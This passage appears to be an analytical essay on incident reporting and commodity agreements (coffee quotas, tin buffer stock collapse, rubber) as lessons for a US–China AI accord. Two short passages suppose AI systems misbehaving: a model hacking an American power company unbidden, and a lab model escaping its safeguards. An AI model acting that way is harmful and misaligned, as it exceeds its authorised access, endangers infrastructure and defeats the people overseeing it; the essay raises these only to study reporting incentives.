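Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. These created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help members carry out their duties. The United States had earlier proposed letting WHO act on unofficial reports without consulting the government first, but negotiators kept the consultation step. They added no penalty for late reports and no compensation for countries that lose trade by reporting promptly. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

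| | US–China channel | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | A "serious" incident, so far undefined | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Two of four criteria, or a listed disease |
| Deadline | None announced | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Contact points | None announced | Available at all times | Available at all times |
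| Use of unofficial sources | None announced | No formal procedure | WHO may use them and demand a reply |
| Penalty for silence | None announced | None | None |

### When it pays to report

Some alerts are close to a coordination problem, whereas a limit on AI development would be a restraint problem. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American power company without anyone having ordered it to, the Chinese government would want the Americans to know that it was an accident. The Americans would want to know too, because retaliating by mistake would be dangerous. The two sides would mainly need a line that somebody answers and a shared vocabulary.

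Even here, the warning has to be believable, because a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, and if it includes logs that the victim can compare with its own.

Many incidents don't threaten the sender with retaliation, and then reporting may simply be costly. Let *b* be what a government gains by reporting, such as outside help or a lower risk of misunderstanding. Let *c* be what it loses once others know, such as trade, customers or secrets. If it keeps quiet, others find out anyway with probability *p*, and it then loses *c* plus an extra amount *L* for having hidden the incident. Reporting is worth *b* − *c*, and silence is worth −*p*(*c* + *L*), so it pays to report when:

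*p* ≥ (*c* − *b*) ÷ (*c* + *L*)

If *b* is larger than *c*, the right-hand side is negative and the government should report even if there is no chance of discovery, as in the power company case. If *b* is 1, *c* is 4 and *L* is 2, it should report only if the chance of discovery is at least one half. If trade bans raise *c* to 10, the chance must be at least three quarters.

WHO's right to use unofficial sources raises *p*, while travel bans like those of 2021 raise *c*. South Africa reported the variant anyway, perhaps partly because other countries' laboratories would soon have found it. The model leaves out professional habit and duty, which probably matter a good deal to the scientists who make the first call.

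For an incident inside an AI laboratory, *p* is low and *c* could be very high. Reporting that a model had escaped its safeguards might reveal how capable it was, and Trump has said he doesn't want to open up American work to China. Chinese officials would have to wonder whether the United States would use an honest report to justify further restrictions on China. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

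Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reported. The governments could also promise not to use an alert as grounds for trade measures, which would lower *c* directly but would be hard to enforce. Keeping alerts confidential would also help, but then no one outside the two governments could tell whether either was sending any.

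## Coffee: an agreement that lost its quotas twice

The International Coffee Organization (ICO), which administers the coffee agreements, has used quotas as a means of control in some periods and not in others, but it collected statistics and held meetings throughout. Comparing these periods gives some idea of what quotas add to reporting, although coffee growing, coffee drinking and world politics also changed over those decades.

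| Agreement | Export quotas |
|---|---|
| 1962 | In force |
| 1968 | In force until December 1972, removed from the treaty in 1973 |
| 1976 | In the treaty from the start, active from 1980 |
| 1983 | Active, suspended in 1986–87, dropped in July 1989 |
| 1994, 2001 and 2007 | None |
| 2022 | None |

The early members were 32 exporters with about 95 percent of world coffee exports and 22 importers with around 90 percent of world imports, according to Dubois's *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*. Dubois ran the ICO's operations for ten years and wrote the history at its director's request, so his praise for the quotas should be read with some caution. In 1962–63 ten developing countries earned more than half their export income from coffee, so they had a great deal to lose if its price collapsed.

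### Indicator prices and export stamps

The 1962 treaty did not automatically link quotas to prices, so the members' council had to vote on every quota change. The council met five times in its first two months. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995) reports that when frost and fire reduced Brazil's exports in 1963, African exporters asked to sell more and the International Coffee Organization refused.

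In March 1965 the members adopted indicator prices, which tracked the New York market for the main kinds of coffee, and set a range of 38 to 44 cents a pound. If the price left the range, a smaller executive board could adjust the quotas within limits.

Arabica beans generally taste milder and cost more than robusta beans. The ICO sorted arabicas into Colombian Milds, Brazilian arabicas and Other Milds, which came mainly from Central America. Robusta came largely from Africa. Climate mostly determines which kind a country can grow, so country quotas were in effect also quotas for kinds of coffee.

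The ICO took several years to get its checks on exports right. In October 1964 it first ruled that importing members must refuse other members' coffee if it came without a certificate of origin. Some exporters then used invalid certificates, arguing that the treaty didn't say they had to be valid. The ICO introduced export stamps on 1 April 1969, according to Dubois. Each stamp stood for a weight of coffee, and an exporter received enough stamps every quarter to cover its quota. Shipments to importing members needed certificates with stamps for the full weight, and customs officers could check these on arrival.

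The stamps worked like ration coupons. An exporter could still publish false production figures, but it couldn't legally bring more coffee into a member country than it had stamps for.

### A quota cut and the coffee that leaked round it

A small quota cut could raise the price a lot, because people hardly drink less coffee when it becomes more expensive. Foli cites an estimate of −0.19 for the short-term price elasticity of world demand, which means that a 10 percent price rise reduces consumption by only about 2 percent. Turned round, and for small changes only, this gives:

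percentage rise in price ≈ percentage cut in supply ÷ 0.19

Suppose importing members buy 50 million bags a year, each weighing about 132 pounds, at $1.10 a pound. The exporters want at least $1.20, so the ICO cuts quotas by 2 million bags, or 4 percent. The price should rise by about 21 percent. The last column shows what happens if half of the withheld coffee reaches the importing members anyway.

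| | Before the cut | Cut holds | Half leaks back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags sold to importing members | 50 million | 48 million | 49 million |
| Price per pound | $1.10 | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Exporters' income from these sales | $7.3 billion | $8.4 billion | $7.9 billion |

The exporters together earn over a billion dollars more by selling less. But each would like to sell a few extra bags at the higher price while the others hold back, so this is a restraint problem.

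The quotas at first exempted sales to a list of countries that drank little coffee, and after 1976 they exempted sales to any country outside the agreement. Exporters sold surplus coffee to these countries at 20 to 40 percent below the price in member countries. At a 30 percent discount, coffee in the example would cost 93 cents a pound outside the agreement. A trader who smuggled it back into a member country could gain about $53 a bag, before paying for transport and false papers. People in the trade called the smuggled coffee "tourist coffee".

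Dubois maintains that there was never enough tourist coffee to undo the quotas' effect on prices. Resentment among importing members may have done more damage, because they policed the system and paid more for their coffee while countries outside the agreement bought it at a discount.

Quotas also did little to stop farmers from growing too much. Foli reports that coffee stocks in producing countries rose from 6.5 million bags in the mid-1950s to 83 million in 1966, more than a year and a half of exports. Brazil paid its growers to destroy 1.7 billion of their 4.1 billion trees between 1962 and 1967. Under the 1968 agreement, larger exporters paid 60 cents into a Diversification Fund for each bag they shipped above 100,000. The fund committed about $73 million to 31 projects, including transport links that later helped Brazil export soybeans and orange juice.

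### The first loss and the return of quotas

In 1971 the United States devalued the dollar, which reduced the real value of exporters' coffee earnings. The exporters wanted a higher price range, and the importers resisted. Foli adds that the exporters couldn't agree on quota levels for the 1972–73 season. Frosts in Brazil were pushing prices up, so exporters also needed less protection. The quotas lapsed in December 1972, and the members extended the treaty without its economic clauses.

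That removed the quotas, the stamps, the Diversification Fund and the physical stock counts that the ICO had begun in 1966. The ICO halved its staff of 150 and became a statistics-only body. It used the quieter years to computerise its trade records. In 1974 its members began serious negotiations on a new agreement.

In July 1975, frost destroyed or badly damaged 1.5 billion of Brazil's 2.9 billion coffee trees. The New York price of Brazilian arabica rose from 68 cents a pound that month to $3.69 in April 1977, and officials in New York and Chicago asked people to drink less coffee.

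Quotas exist to keep prices up, but under the 1976 agreement they would stay inactive until prices fell, so neither importers nor exporters had to give up much straight away. Importers wanted farmers to plant more and exporters to keep reserves for the next frost, so the negotiators based up to 30 percent of the total quota on the stocks each country held. Exporters had reason to want quotas later because they were replanting heavily and could expect a glut once the new trees matured.

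Prices stayed too high for quotas until 1980. When they fell, the members activated the quota rules in the existing treaty, with a price range of $1.20 to $1.40 a pound. By then some Latin American producers had been buying coffee futures together to support the price, so importers had reason to prefer quotas they could vote on.

The ICO's survival made it easier to restore quotas, because its current trade figures, experienced staff and regular meeting place would have taken time to rebuild. But the Coffee Study Group had prepared a quota treaty within four years without inheriting such an organisation. The frost and the United States' willingness to take part probably mattered more than the ICO's survival.

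### The vote of July 1989

Prices rose again in late 1985, and in February 1986 the members suspended the quotas, as the agreement provided. The members should have restored them later that year, but a dispute over market shares delayed this until 1987.

The dispute was largely about the historical distribution of quotas. Basic quotas had favoured Brazil and Colombia from the start, and smaller exporters kept asking for more. One country's share could grow only if another's shrank, and Brazil had the most to give up because its share was the largest. When members renewed the agreement in 1983, they mostly kept the old distribution.

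Meanwhile drinkers were turning to milder coffee. American shoppers spent about $210 million on gourmet coffee in 1983 and roughly three times as much in 1989, according to Foli, and importers complained that the quotas kept them from buying enough of the beans they wanted. Quotas changed in response to the average price of Other Milds and robusta, so a low price for one could hide strong demand for the other. Many producers of Other Milds also had little storage space and sold their surplus outside the agreement at a discount, even though they could see that buyers in member countries wanted it at full price.

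The 1983 agreement set penalties for exporters that exceeded their quotas, starting with a cut to their later quotas equal to 110 percent of the excess. But Foli reports that the ICO failed to impose the penalties.

American policy had changed too. The Office of the US Trade Representative, which favoured free trade, now represented the United States at the ICO. Dubois also mentions a World Bank working paper which argued that many Other Milds producers would be better off without quotas, because their coffee would hold its price.

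The agreement was due to expire in September 1989, and on 3 July its members voted on two proposals. The European Community and most exporters wanted to extend it for a year, with separate quotas for sales to non-members, and then negotiate a universal quota covering all exports. The Other Milds producers, Indonesia and the United States wanted to raise the share of mild arabicas to 48 percent immediately. Canada and three Nordic countries voted for this plan, while the European Community abstained. Neither proposal won the majorities it needed among both exporters and importers, so the members extended the agreement without its economic clauses.

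Both proposals would have kept quotas in some form. The members lost the quotas because they couldn't agree on how to divide the market, even though most still wanted some limit.

### Who lost and who gained

Brazil, Colombia and Mexico put large amounts of coffee on the market, and the New York price of Brazilian arabica fell from $1.15 a pound in June 1989 to 78 cents in July. The price averaged around 70 cents over the next four years. Some of that coffee came from stocks that exporters had built up under the quotas, so the first fall probably exaggerates the lasting effect of losing the quotas.

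Growers lost most, and Dubois writes that in many countries what they were paid often no longer left any profit. The Other Milds producers who had voted for change also lost, because the price of every kind of coffee fell. Coffee companies in importing countries got cheaper beans, and drinkers benefited to the extent that companies passed on the saving. Countries outside the agreement lost their special discount, but market prices were now much lower.

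Prices recovered after another Brazilian frost in 1994, but the higher prices led farmers to plant more trees, and by the end of 2000 coffee was cheaper than it had been after 1989. The ICO's composite price averaged about 128 cents in the 1980s and 54 cents from 2000 to 2004. Exporting countries' annual coffee earnings fell from $10.2 billion to $6.2 billion. The end of quotas did not cause all of this decline, since the new planting followed a frost that would have happened anyway.

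### Were the quotas worth keeping?

Dubois estimates that the quotas raised exporters' earnings by about 30 percent, or over $40 billion between 1964 and 1989. He bases this partly on statistical models and partly on a long-run comparison of inflation-adjusted prices. Prices averaged about 185 cents a pound from 1963 to 1989, compared with 125 cents before and 130 cents after. But his quota period includes the years after the 1975 frost, when prices were at their highest and no quotas were operating. The earlier period includes the Great Depression and two world wars. The models are therefore better evidence than the averages.

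Even if the estimate is right, the $40 billion was largely a transfer from people who drank coffee to countries that exported it. The transfer was also wasteful, because farmers grew coffee that nobody would drink for years, if ever, and governments paid to store it. The 1976 rule on stocks made this worse. For example, if members divided 15 million bags of quota in proportion to stocks totaling 50 million bags, a country with small stocks that stored another million bags would gain nearly 300,000 bags of quota, all of which other countries would lose. If every country increased its stocks by a tenth, their shares would stay the same and they would all pay for more storage.

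Quotas based on past exports also held back countries that could have grown coffee more cheaply or grown the kinds that people increasingly wanted. Because permission to export was scarce, it was worth money. The gain could go to exporters with good connections to the officials who granted permission, rather than to farmers.

The quotas changed what exporters shipped and probably raised the price, but they also created expensive stockpiles of coffee, so their end was not simply a failure. Many small farmers were still better off under the quotas than afterwards. Governments could have helped those farmers with less waste by paying them directly or helping them grow something else, but no programme of similar scale replaced the quotas after 1989.

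### Exporters try without the importers

Exporters had tried to support the price by themselves long before the ICO existed. Brazilian states began holding coffee off the market in 1906, which raised prices at first but encouraged overproduction.

In September 1993, 28 countries that produced nearly 90 percent of the world's coffee formed the Association of Coffee Producing Countries. Its members agreed to hold back a percentage of the coffee they had ready for export. A market analyst quoted by Foli called the arrangement "an honesty plan" because consuming countries weren't involved. Prices nevertheless rose from under 70 cents a pound in October 1993 to over a dollar in May 1994.

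That was a better start than most people in the market had expected, but it didn't last. The 1994 frost soon raised prices far more than the plan had, and the high prices led growers to plant more coffee. In 2000 the association tried to hold back a fifth of exports. It gave up the next year and closed in 2002. As in 1959, no importing country was checking the members' shipments. Vietnam, which was not a founder, had also become one of the largest producers.

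### Why quotas did not return a second time

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two negotiations. In the 1970s, importers faced a shortage and wanted something from the exporters. After 1989, they had plenty of cheap coffee and little reason to help raise the price.

The American political motive had also faded. President Kennedy's administration had supported the 1962 agreement because it feared that economic failure in Latin America would spread communism, but the Cold War was over by the early 1990s. American officials still talked about a universal quota with a separate price mechanism for each kind of bean, but American coffee companies wanted a free market. In September 1993 the United States announced that it was leaving the ICO, saying, "We simply do not have the support at home". It had been paying about 19 percent of the organization's budget.

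The exporters still had to agree on how to divide the quotas, the question that had split them in 1989, and this became harder as production shifted between countries. Vietnam now holds 15.3 percent of exporting members' votes, second only to Brazil's 27.4 percent, according to the International Coffee Organization (2026). Quotas based on 1980s exports would have given Vietnam very little, and updated quotas would have had to take a large share from older producers.

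Many exporting countries had also closed or weakened the state marketing boards that once controlled their coffee sales. A government with no control over private exporters can't easily keep to a quota. Most of these boards were still in place when quotas returned after a gap of about seven years that began in the 1970s.

### The agreements since 1994

The members kept the ICO but gave it a smaller job. Its main staff fell from 93 in 1983–84 to 38 in 1994–95. The 1994 agreement had no means of influencing the market directly, and later ones added work on sustainability, finance for small farmers and cooperation with companies. When prices were low again in 2018, the council could no longer cut exports, as it could have under the 1983 agreement. It passed a resolution that led to five consultations with over 2,000 participants and a meeting of company heads.

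The United States rejoined in 2005, partly because of the International Coffee Organization (ICO)'s appeals over the crisis in producing countries, but had left again by 2019. The ICO's *Progress report on achieving the objectives of the 2007 Agreement* (2019) counts 50 members, with 98 percent of world coffee production and nearly two-thirds of consumption.

Membership has held up better than reporting. According to the same progress report, only about 52 percent of exporting members regularly sent their monthly trade figures, and around 37 percent of members sent no data at all. Importing members did better. Some governments lacked money or staff, some had to collect the figures from several agencies, and some coffee crossed land borders unrecorded. Chayes and Chayes would expect causes like these, and the ICO has responded mainly with training and simpler rules. It also fills gaps with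 data from other sources.

The end of the quotas removed a strong incentive to report. An exporting country once needed the ICO's stamps to sell in its most valuable markets. Now it can send the ICO nothing and still sell its coffee and read the statistics that other countries help produce. Without comparable reporting rates from the quota years, it is hard to say how much of the decline this explains. But if so many members of a treaty system more than fifty years old fail to report, the companies in a new AI accord may not keep reporting for long either.

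One voluntary programme may have changed behaviour. In 2002 the ICO set quality targets for exported coffee, such as no more than 86 defective beans in a 300-gram sample of arabica. By 2013, countries with about two-thirds of exports were reporting on quality. The share of their coffee that met the targets rose from 85 percent in 2005 to 94 percent in 2012. Independent grading for the London robusta market showed a much larger improvement, with the share of coffee below the standard falling from 92.9 percent to 5.5 percent over the same period. But the pass rate for arabica on the New York market stayed at around 80 percent. Since the same voluntary targets covered both, much of the improvement probably had another cause, perhaps a change in what robusta buyers would accept.

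Governments and journalists still use the statistics. Brazil's delegate told the council in March 2026 that his country relied on them for several of its operations, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Decisions and Resolutions adopted at the 141st Session* (2026). Business Today's *The world is growing more coffee than it may drink* (2026) used the ICO's figures to report falling prices and an expected surplus of 3 million bags for 2025–26. Exporters can anticipate a surplus, but they have no agreed way to keep it off the market.

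Money is tight at the International Coffee Organization (ICO). About 76 percent of contributions for 2025–26 had arrived by March 2026, roughly halfway through the coffee year. Russia owed two years' contributions, and the ICO first had to check whether British sanctions allowed it to accept them. Brazil wants the organisation to cut spending and staff, according to the ICO's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026).

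The 2022 agreement would change how members share votes and costs, and it would give coffee companies and civil society a formal advisory role. By February 2026, talks on who should sit on the new advisory board were deadlocked. The agreement needs ratification by members with two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers' votes. By 24 March 2026, it had 28.3 percent and 16.7 percent respectively.

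The European Union holds 66.6 percent of the importers' votes, so the agreement can't enter into force without it. The EU's governments approved signature on 24 February 2026, as the Council of the European Union's *Decisione (UE) 2026/1172 del Consiglio* (2026) shows. The EU's delegate hoped to complete ratification by the end of the year. On the exporters' side, adding both Brazil and Colombia would bring the total to only 65.4 percent, just short of what the agreement needs.

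Until then the 2007 agreement continues. Its members have extended it to 1 February 2028, according to the International Coffee Organization's *ICC Résolution 486* (2025). The treaty allows up to eight years of extensions after its original ten, so it can last until February 2029 at the latest.

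## Tin and rubber: agreements that ended when the money ran out or members left

Members of the tin and rubber agreements jointly owned stocks of metal and rubber, which someone had to dispose of once the members stopped defending a price. The tin organisation had also borrowed about £300 million from banks. By contrast, the International Coffee Organization had no stocks to sell or lenders to repay when its quotas lapsed, and exporters could ship more coffee.

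### How the tin agreements worked

Six tin agreements followed one another between 1956 and 1989. Producing and consuming countries ran them together through the International Tin Council in London. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, explains that the council could restrict members' exports and could also trade through a buffer stock. The first agreement set a floor of £640 a tonne and a ceiling of £880, and divided the range between them into thirds:

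| Market price per tonne | What the manager of the buffer stock did |
|---|---|
| £640 or less | Had to buy |
| £640 to £720 | Could buy |
| £720 to £800 | Stayed out, unless the council decided otherwise |
| £800 to £880 | Could sell |
| £880 or more | Had to sell |

The members expected to balance supply and demand mainly through export controls and to use the buffer stock to correct any remaining imbalance. Producers funded the first stock with cash and metal equivalent to 25,000 tonnes of tin.

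The price stayed within the range about 70 percent of the time in the council's first 23 years, but the council may not deserve much of the credit. By 1955 the United States had built up a strategic stockpile of 350,000 tonnes, enough to supply the world for two years. Smith and Schink concluded in 1976 that the timing of American sales from this stockpile had steadied the market more than the council did. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) finds that tin prices varied less in years with an agreement than in years without one, but this comparison can't separate the council's effect from the stockpile's.

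The buffer stock first ran out of money in 1958, while defending the floor price. The council carried on because the stock still owned a lot of tin and had no bank loans and few if any unpaid trades. In 1965 the members allowed the council to borrow against its tin, which meant that a failed defence of the floor price could now leave debts.

### Why the export controls stopped working

By the late 1970s many producing countries wanted the agreement to raise their income as well as steady the price. The council regularly raised its price range and never lowered it. It raised the range again in late 1981, although tin consumption that year was only 85 percent of production. Malaysia had made the market look stronger than it was by secretly buying tin, as its government admitted in 1986.

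High prices encouraged countries outside the agreement to mine more. Brazil, which had the lowest costs in the world, never joined, and its output rose from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988. Bolivia and the United States stayed out of the sixth agreement, which began in 1982. The remaining producers cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years. But in 1984 Brazil exported 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total, and smugglers in South-East Asia moved a similar amount. The share of world production under the council's control fell from 74 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 1984.

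Buyers also learned to use less tin in their products or, as the World Bank notes, switched to other metals such as aluminium. World tin consumption was barely higher in 1988 than in 1979. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concluded that commodity agreements need both realistic prices and control of a large share of production.

### Borrowing and buying forward

As the export controls failed, the buffer stock manager had to buy the surplus tin. The stock took in 51,665 tonnes in 1982 alone, more than a quarter of a year's world consumption. Governments were supposed to finance 30,000 tonnes under the sixth agreement but contributed enough for only 20,000.

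The manager stretched the money with forward contracts, which are agreements to buy at a fixed price on a later date. According to SUNS (1987), a news service on development, these required a down payment of only 10 percent. At £9,000 a tonne, £9 million buys 1,000 tonnes outright but covers the down payment on 10,000 tonnes. The extra demand supports the price until the contracts fall due. The buyer then has to find the other £81 million, sell the contracts or replace them with new ones.

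Higher prices also raised the value of the tin the council had pledged to its banks, so it could borrow more and buy more tin. Mallory compares the result to a pyramid scheme that was likely to collapse without new money from governments.

Exchange rates made the council's position more fragile. It set its price range in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but it traded and borrowed in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor price in pounds increased from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. This made each purchase more expensive but kept up the value of the council's collateral. When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the sterling price of tin fell.

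Banks wanted tin worth 125 percent of what they lent as collateral. For a loan of £80 million, the council would have had to pledge tin worth £100 million. If the price then fell by 10 percent, it would have had to pledge another £10 million of tin or repay £8 million. The council had already used up its cash and couldn't provide all the collateral its creditors demanded.

The council published detailed statistics on the tin industry but told its own members little about the buffer stock. They received edited quarterly reports, months late, because a trader could have profited from current information. In 1983, Britain and the European Community tried to get better reports, but the members couldn't agree on a change.

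Better information might have brought on the crisis earlier, when the debts were smaller, but it might not have prevented it. In May 1985 the council's executive chairman clearly warned members that the market could collapse and leave the council unable to repay its debts. Malaysia had enough votes to block a lower floor price, and producers didn't want tighter export controls that would mainly help Brazil, so the members went five months without agreeing on a response.

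### The default and the lawsuits

On 24 October 1985 the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that the buffer stock was suspending operations for lack of funds. The exchange immediately stopped trading in tin, and the Kuala Lumpur exchange did the same. The council's auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million. The council owed a third of this to sixteen financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. About 120,800 tonnes of tin, equal to eight months of world consumption, had to be sold.

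The creditors proposed a new company that would take over the council's tin and debts and sell the metal over three years. Governments would contribute £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. Most members conditionally supported a revised plan, but Indonesia and Thailand vetoed it on 6 March 1986. Indonesia objected that its £15 million share was out of proportion to what it would gain. Alan Clark, Britain's trade minister, told Parliament the next day that Britain had been prepared to accept its share of the liabilities (Hansard, 1986).

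The exchange then settled its members' outstanding contracts at £6,250 a tonne, and later that month the market price fell below £4,000. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines and Thailand 40 percent, and the two countries lost a total of 13,500 mining jobs. The council's collapse made the slump worse, but its earlier purchases had kept some of those mines open through a recession. Tin trading in London did not resume until 1 June 1989, about 44 months after it stopped (Los Angeles Times, *London Metal Exchange Will Resume Tin Trading*, 1989).

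The creditors sued the member governments in the English courts. They argued either that the council had no legal existence apart from its members, that the members shared liability for its debts like partners in a firm, or that it had acted only as the members' agent. In 1988 the Court of Appeal dismissed the claims by two votes to one. The majority held that the treaty had created a separate legal entity, and found nothing in the text that made governments responsible for its contracts. The judges still considered the governments "at least morally obliged" to provide the money. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1989.

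In December 1989 the governments paid £182.5 million to settle, without admitting liability. Mallory estimates that this covered about 40 percent of the creditors' claims. Britain and Japan had made the deal possible by offering more than their share.

The debts ended the council's statistical work too. A court ordered the council to disclose its assets, and the creditors then obtained the money in its administrative account. The council had to dismiss its staff and close in July 1988. The treaty stayed in force until 30 June 1989 because the members had extended it for two years, even though the council no longer controlled exports or traded tin.

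### The tin study group that never started

Governments still wanted tin statistics, so council members set up a trust fund for UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, to continue the work temporarily. In April 1989 a UN conference adopted terms for a permanent statistics-only body, the International Tin Study Group. The text in Tractatenblad's *Statuut van de Internationale Studiegroep voor Tin* (1990) forbids the group to trade in tin, make futures contracts or take on financial obligations for such purposes, so that it couldn't run up debts like the council's. Members would only have to use their "best endeavours" to supply data.

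The International Tin Study Group never came into being. Its terms were to take effect once accepted by countries that held 70 percent of the tin trade, according to shares listed in an annex. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference of the International Tin Study Group* still lists them as not in force. Eleven countries and the European Union have accepted the terms, with no new acceptances since 1992. The eleven countries hold about 37 percent of the trade in the annex. Even counting every country that then belonged to the European Community, the total is only 52 percent. Adding the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany to the eleven would have raised the total to 71 percent, but none of the four accepted.

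From 1990 the countries that had accepted could also have started the group by themselves, but they didn't. The official record doesn't include a reason. The memory of the debts may have put some governments off, but governments still formed a similar group for copper, whose terms of reference took effect in January 1992 (United Nations, *Terms of Reference of the International Copper Study Group*). Perhaps governments saw little need for a new tin organisation while UNCTAD's secretariat was reporting on the market, as it still did in *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995).

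### Rubber and the Asian financial crisis

The natural rubber agreement of 1979, which governments replaced with similar ones in 1987 and 1995, used a buffer stock and no export quotas. The International Natural Rubber Organization (INRO) compared the market price with a reference price. Its buffer stock manager could buy rubber when the market price was 15 percent below the reference price and had to buy at 20 percent below. Likewise, the manager could sell at 15 percent above and had to sell at 20 percent above. Members regularly reviewed the reference price and could move it towards the market price, so the floor was less likely to stay at an unrealistic level.

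INRO measured these prices in a special unit, the average of the Malaysian and Singapore cent, which appears in the text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2007). During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, both currencies fell against the dollar. The invented figures below show how the price in this unit could rise while foreign buyers paid less:

| | Before the currencies fell | Afterwards |
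|---|---|---|
| Price of a kilogram in dollars | $1.10 | $0.99 |
| Dollar value of 100 special cents | $0.55 | $0.42 |
| Price of a kilogram in special cents | 200 | 236 |

If the reference price was 200, the manager could sell at 230 or above. The dollar price had fallen by 10 percent because demand was weak, yet the rules now allowed the manager to add rubber to the market. The World Bank reports that the depreciations triggered releases from the stock.

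The size of the stock suggests that the manager did more than sell. It grew from some 30,000 tonnes in July 1998 (Farmers Weekly, *Thai withdrawal threat to INRO*, 1998) to about 140,000 tonnes by October 1999 (Farmers Weekly, *Thai withdrawal ends rubber pact*, 1999). The manager must therefore have bought much more than he sold in the final fifteen months, so the sales probably came earlier. The weak currencies may also have hurt producers by keeping the measured price too high for the manager to start buying sooner.

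Thailand, which grew more than 30 percent of the world's natural rubber, and Malaysia decided in August 1998 to leave INRO. They wanted an organisation of producers that would hold supply below demand (Farmers Weekly, *Rubber agreements about to end*, 1998). Sri Lanka followed a year later, which left Indonesia, Ivory Coast and Nigeria as the only producing members (Farmers Weekly, *Sri Lanka out of rubber organisation*, 1999). The producers who left wanted INRO to set prices, but the agreement was meant to steady them around the market trend. That had little appeal for these producers because rubber had fallen to a 30-year low in 1999.

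The remaining members ended the agreement on 13 October 1999 and planned to decide in December how to dispose of the rubber stock. The rules gave them up to three years to sell it. The stock was only about 2 percent of a year's world production, far less than the eight months' supply of tin left over in 1985, but the World Bank says its release flooded the market. INRO did not become a statistics-only body. There was less need for it to, because a separate International Rubber Study Group already collected rubber statistics and continued to do so.

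Rubber producers later tried to limit exports without the importing countries' help. Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia agreed to withhold 615,000 tonnes between March and August 2016, according to European Rubber Journal's *Major producers withdraw natural rubber supply* (2016). The Sun's *ITRC, not very successful in stabilising rubber prices* reports a Malaysian deputy minister's later complaint that Thailand and Indonesia had not kept to the scheme. The complaint came from a competing exporter, but it is consistent with what happened when coffee producers restricted exports without importers to check them.

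### What members had to settle

| Control that stopped | What remained to settle | What happened to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee quotas, 1989 | No joint stock or trading debts | Continued with a smaller staff |
| Tin buffer stock, 1958 | Tin, but no bank loans | Continued |
| Tin buffer stock, 1985 | 120,800 tonnes of tin and £897 million in gross liabilities | Closed in 1988 |
| Rubber buffer stock, 1999 | About 140,000 tonnes of rubber | Lost its agreement and sold its stock |

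Borrowing did more damage than the buffer stock. Members who pay for a stock in cash can lose what they put in, but no lender can seize the organisation's administrative budget. Mallory notes that after the tin crisis, the rubber agreement limited each member's liability to its contributions. This protected governments from a repeat of the tin lawsuits but didn't stop Thailand from leaving.

Even without debts, a jointly owned stockpile complicates leaving. The 1987 rubber agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office (1993), has an article on settling accounts with members that withdraw. The coffee agreement had no joint stockpile, so a country that left had no share to reclaim.

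The tin agreement's collapse may also have harmed agreements that owed nothing to its creditors. In *International commodity control* (1995), Gilbert argued that it spread the belief that stabilisation couldn't work, so producers made less effort to resolve their disputes and consumer governments became more suspicious of the agreements. Mallory found no direct link, since the cocoa agreement reached its own crisis in the same month as tin, the coffee agreement had different problems, and the rubber agreement was healthy. The rubber agreement ended less than ten years later, but low prices and a quarrel over INRO's purpose gave Thailand and Malaysia enough reason to leave, whatever they thought about tin.

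## Wheat, sugar, cocoa and metals: bodies that live on as collectors of statistics

The tin and rubber organisations closed after their controls failed, but the organisations for wheat, sugar and cocoa survived and, like the coffee organisation, still collect figures and hold meetings. Other international bodies for cotton, metals, oil and grain have collected figures from the start and never had a quota or buffer stock. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from several of these bodies, so there is now some evidence of what happens when a large member leaves.

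### A century of agreements

The World Bank lists 22 agreements and cartels for goods other than oil that began before or during the Second World War, and seven that began after it. Members of the post-war agreements produced about 65 percent of world supply on average, but only about 20 percent for wheat. The Bank also compared the size of yearly price changes with and without an agreement.

| Commodity | Post-war agreements | Price changes during agreements | What remains |
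|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1949–71 | Smaller | International Grains Council |
| Sugar | 1953–84 | Larger | International Sugar Organization |
| Tin | 1954–85 | Smaller | No successor |
| Coffee | 1962–89 | About the same | International Coffee Organization |
| Cocoa | 1964–65 and 1972–93 | About the same | International Cocoa Organization |
| Rubber | 1979–99 | About the same | A separate study group |

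These comparisons are weak evidence of whether the controls worked. The Bank treats 1953 to 1984 as a single period for sugar, although members had no quotas in about a third of those years. It therefore counts the rough tripling of the sugar price in 1974, when no quotas were in force, as a price change during an agreement. In wheat, the American and Canadian governments held very large stocks in the 1950s and 1960s, which probably did more to steady the price than a treaty whose members grew a fifth of the world's wheat.

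By the mid-1990s nearly all the controls had gone. Gilbert (1996) called his article, *International Commodity Agreements*, "an obituary notice", although the rubber agreement still had three years to run. The South Centre's *Commodity Market Stabilisation and Commodity Risk Management* (2004) sets out his argument at length. He argues that the tin agreement collapsed because it ran out of money, whereas coffee and cocoa members no longer wanted to continue theirs. The World Bank gives more weight to market forces, especially new producers outside the agreements. I don't think this conflicts with Gilbert's account.

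 New producers made the controls more expensive to keep, and governments then had to decide whether they were still worth it.

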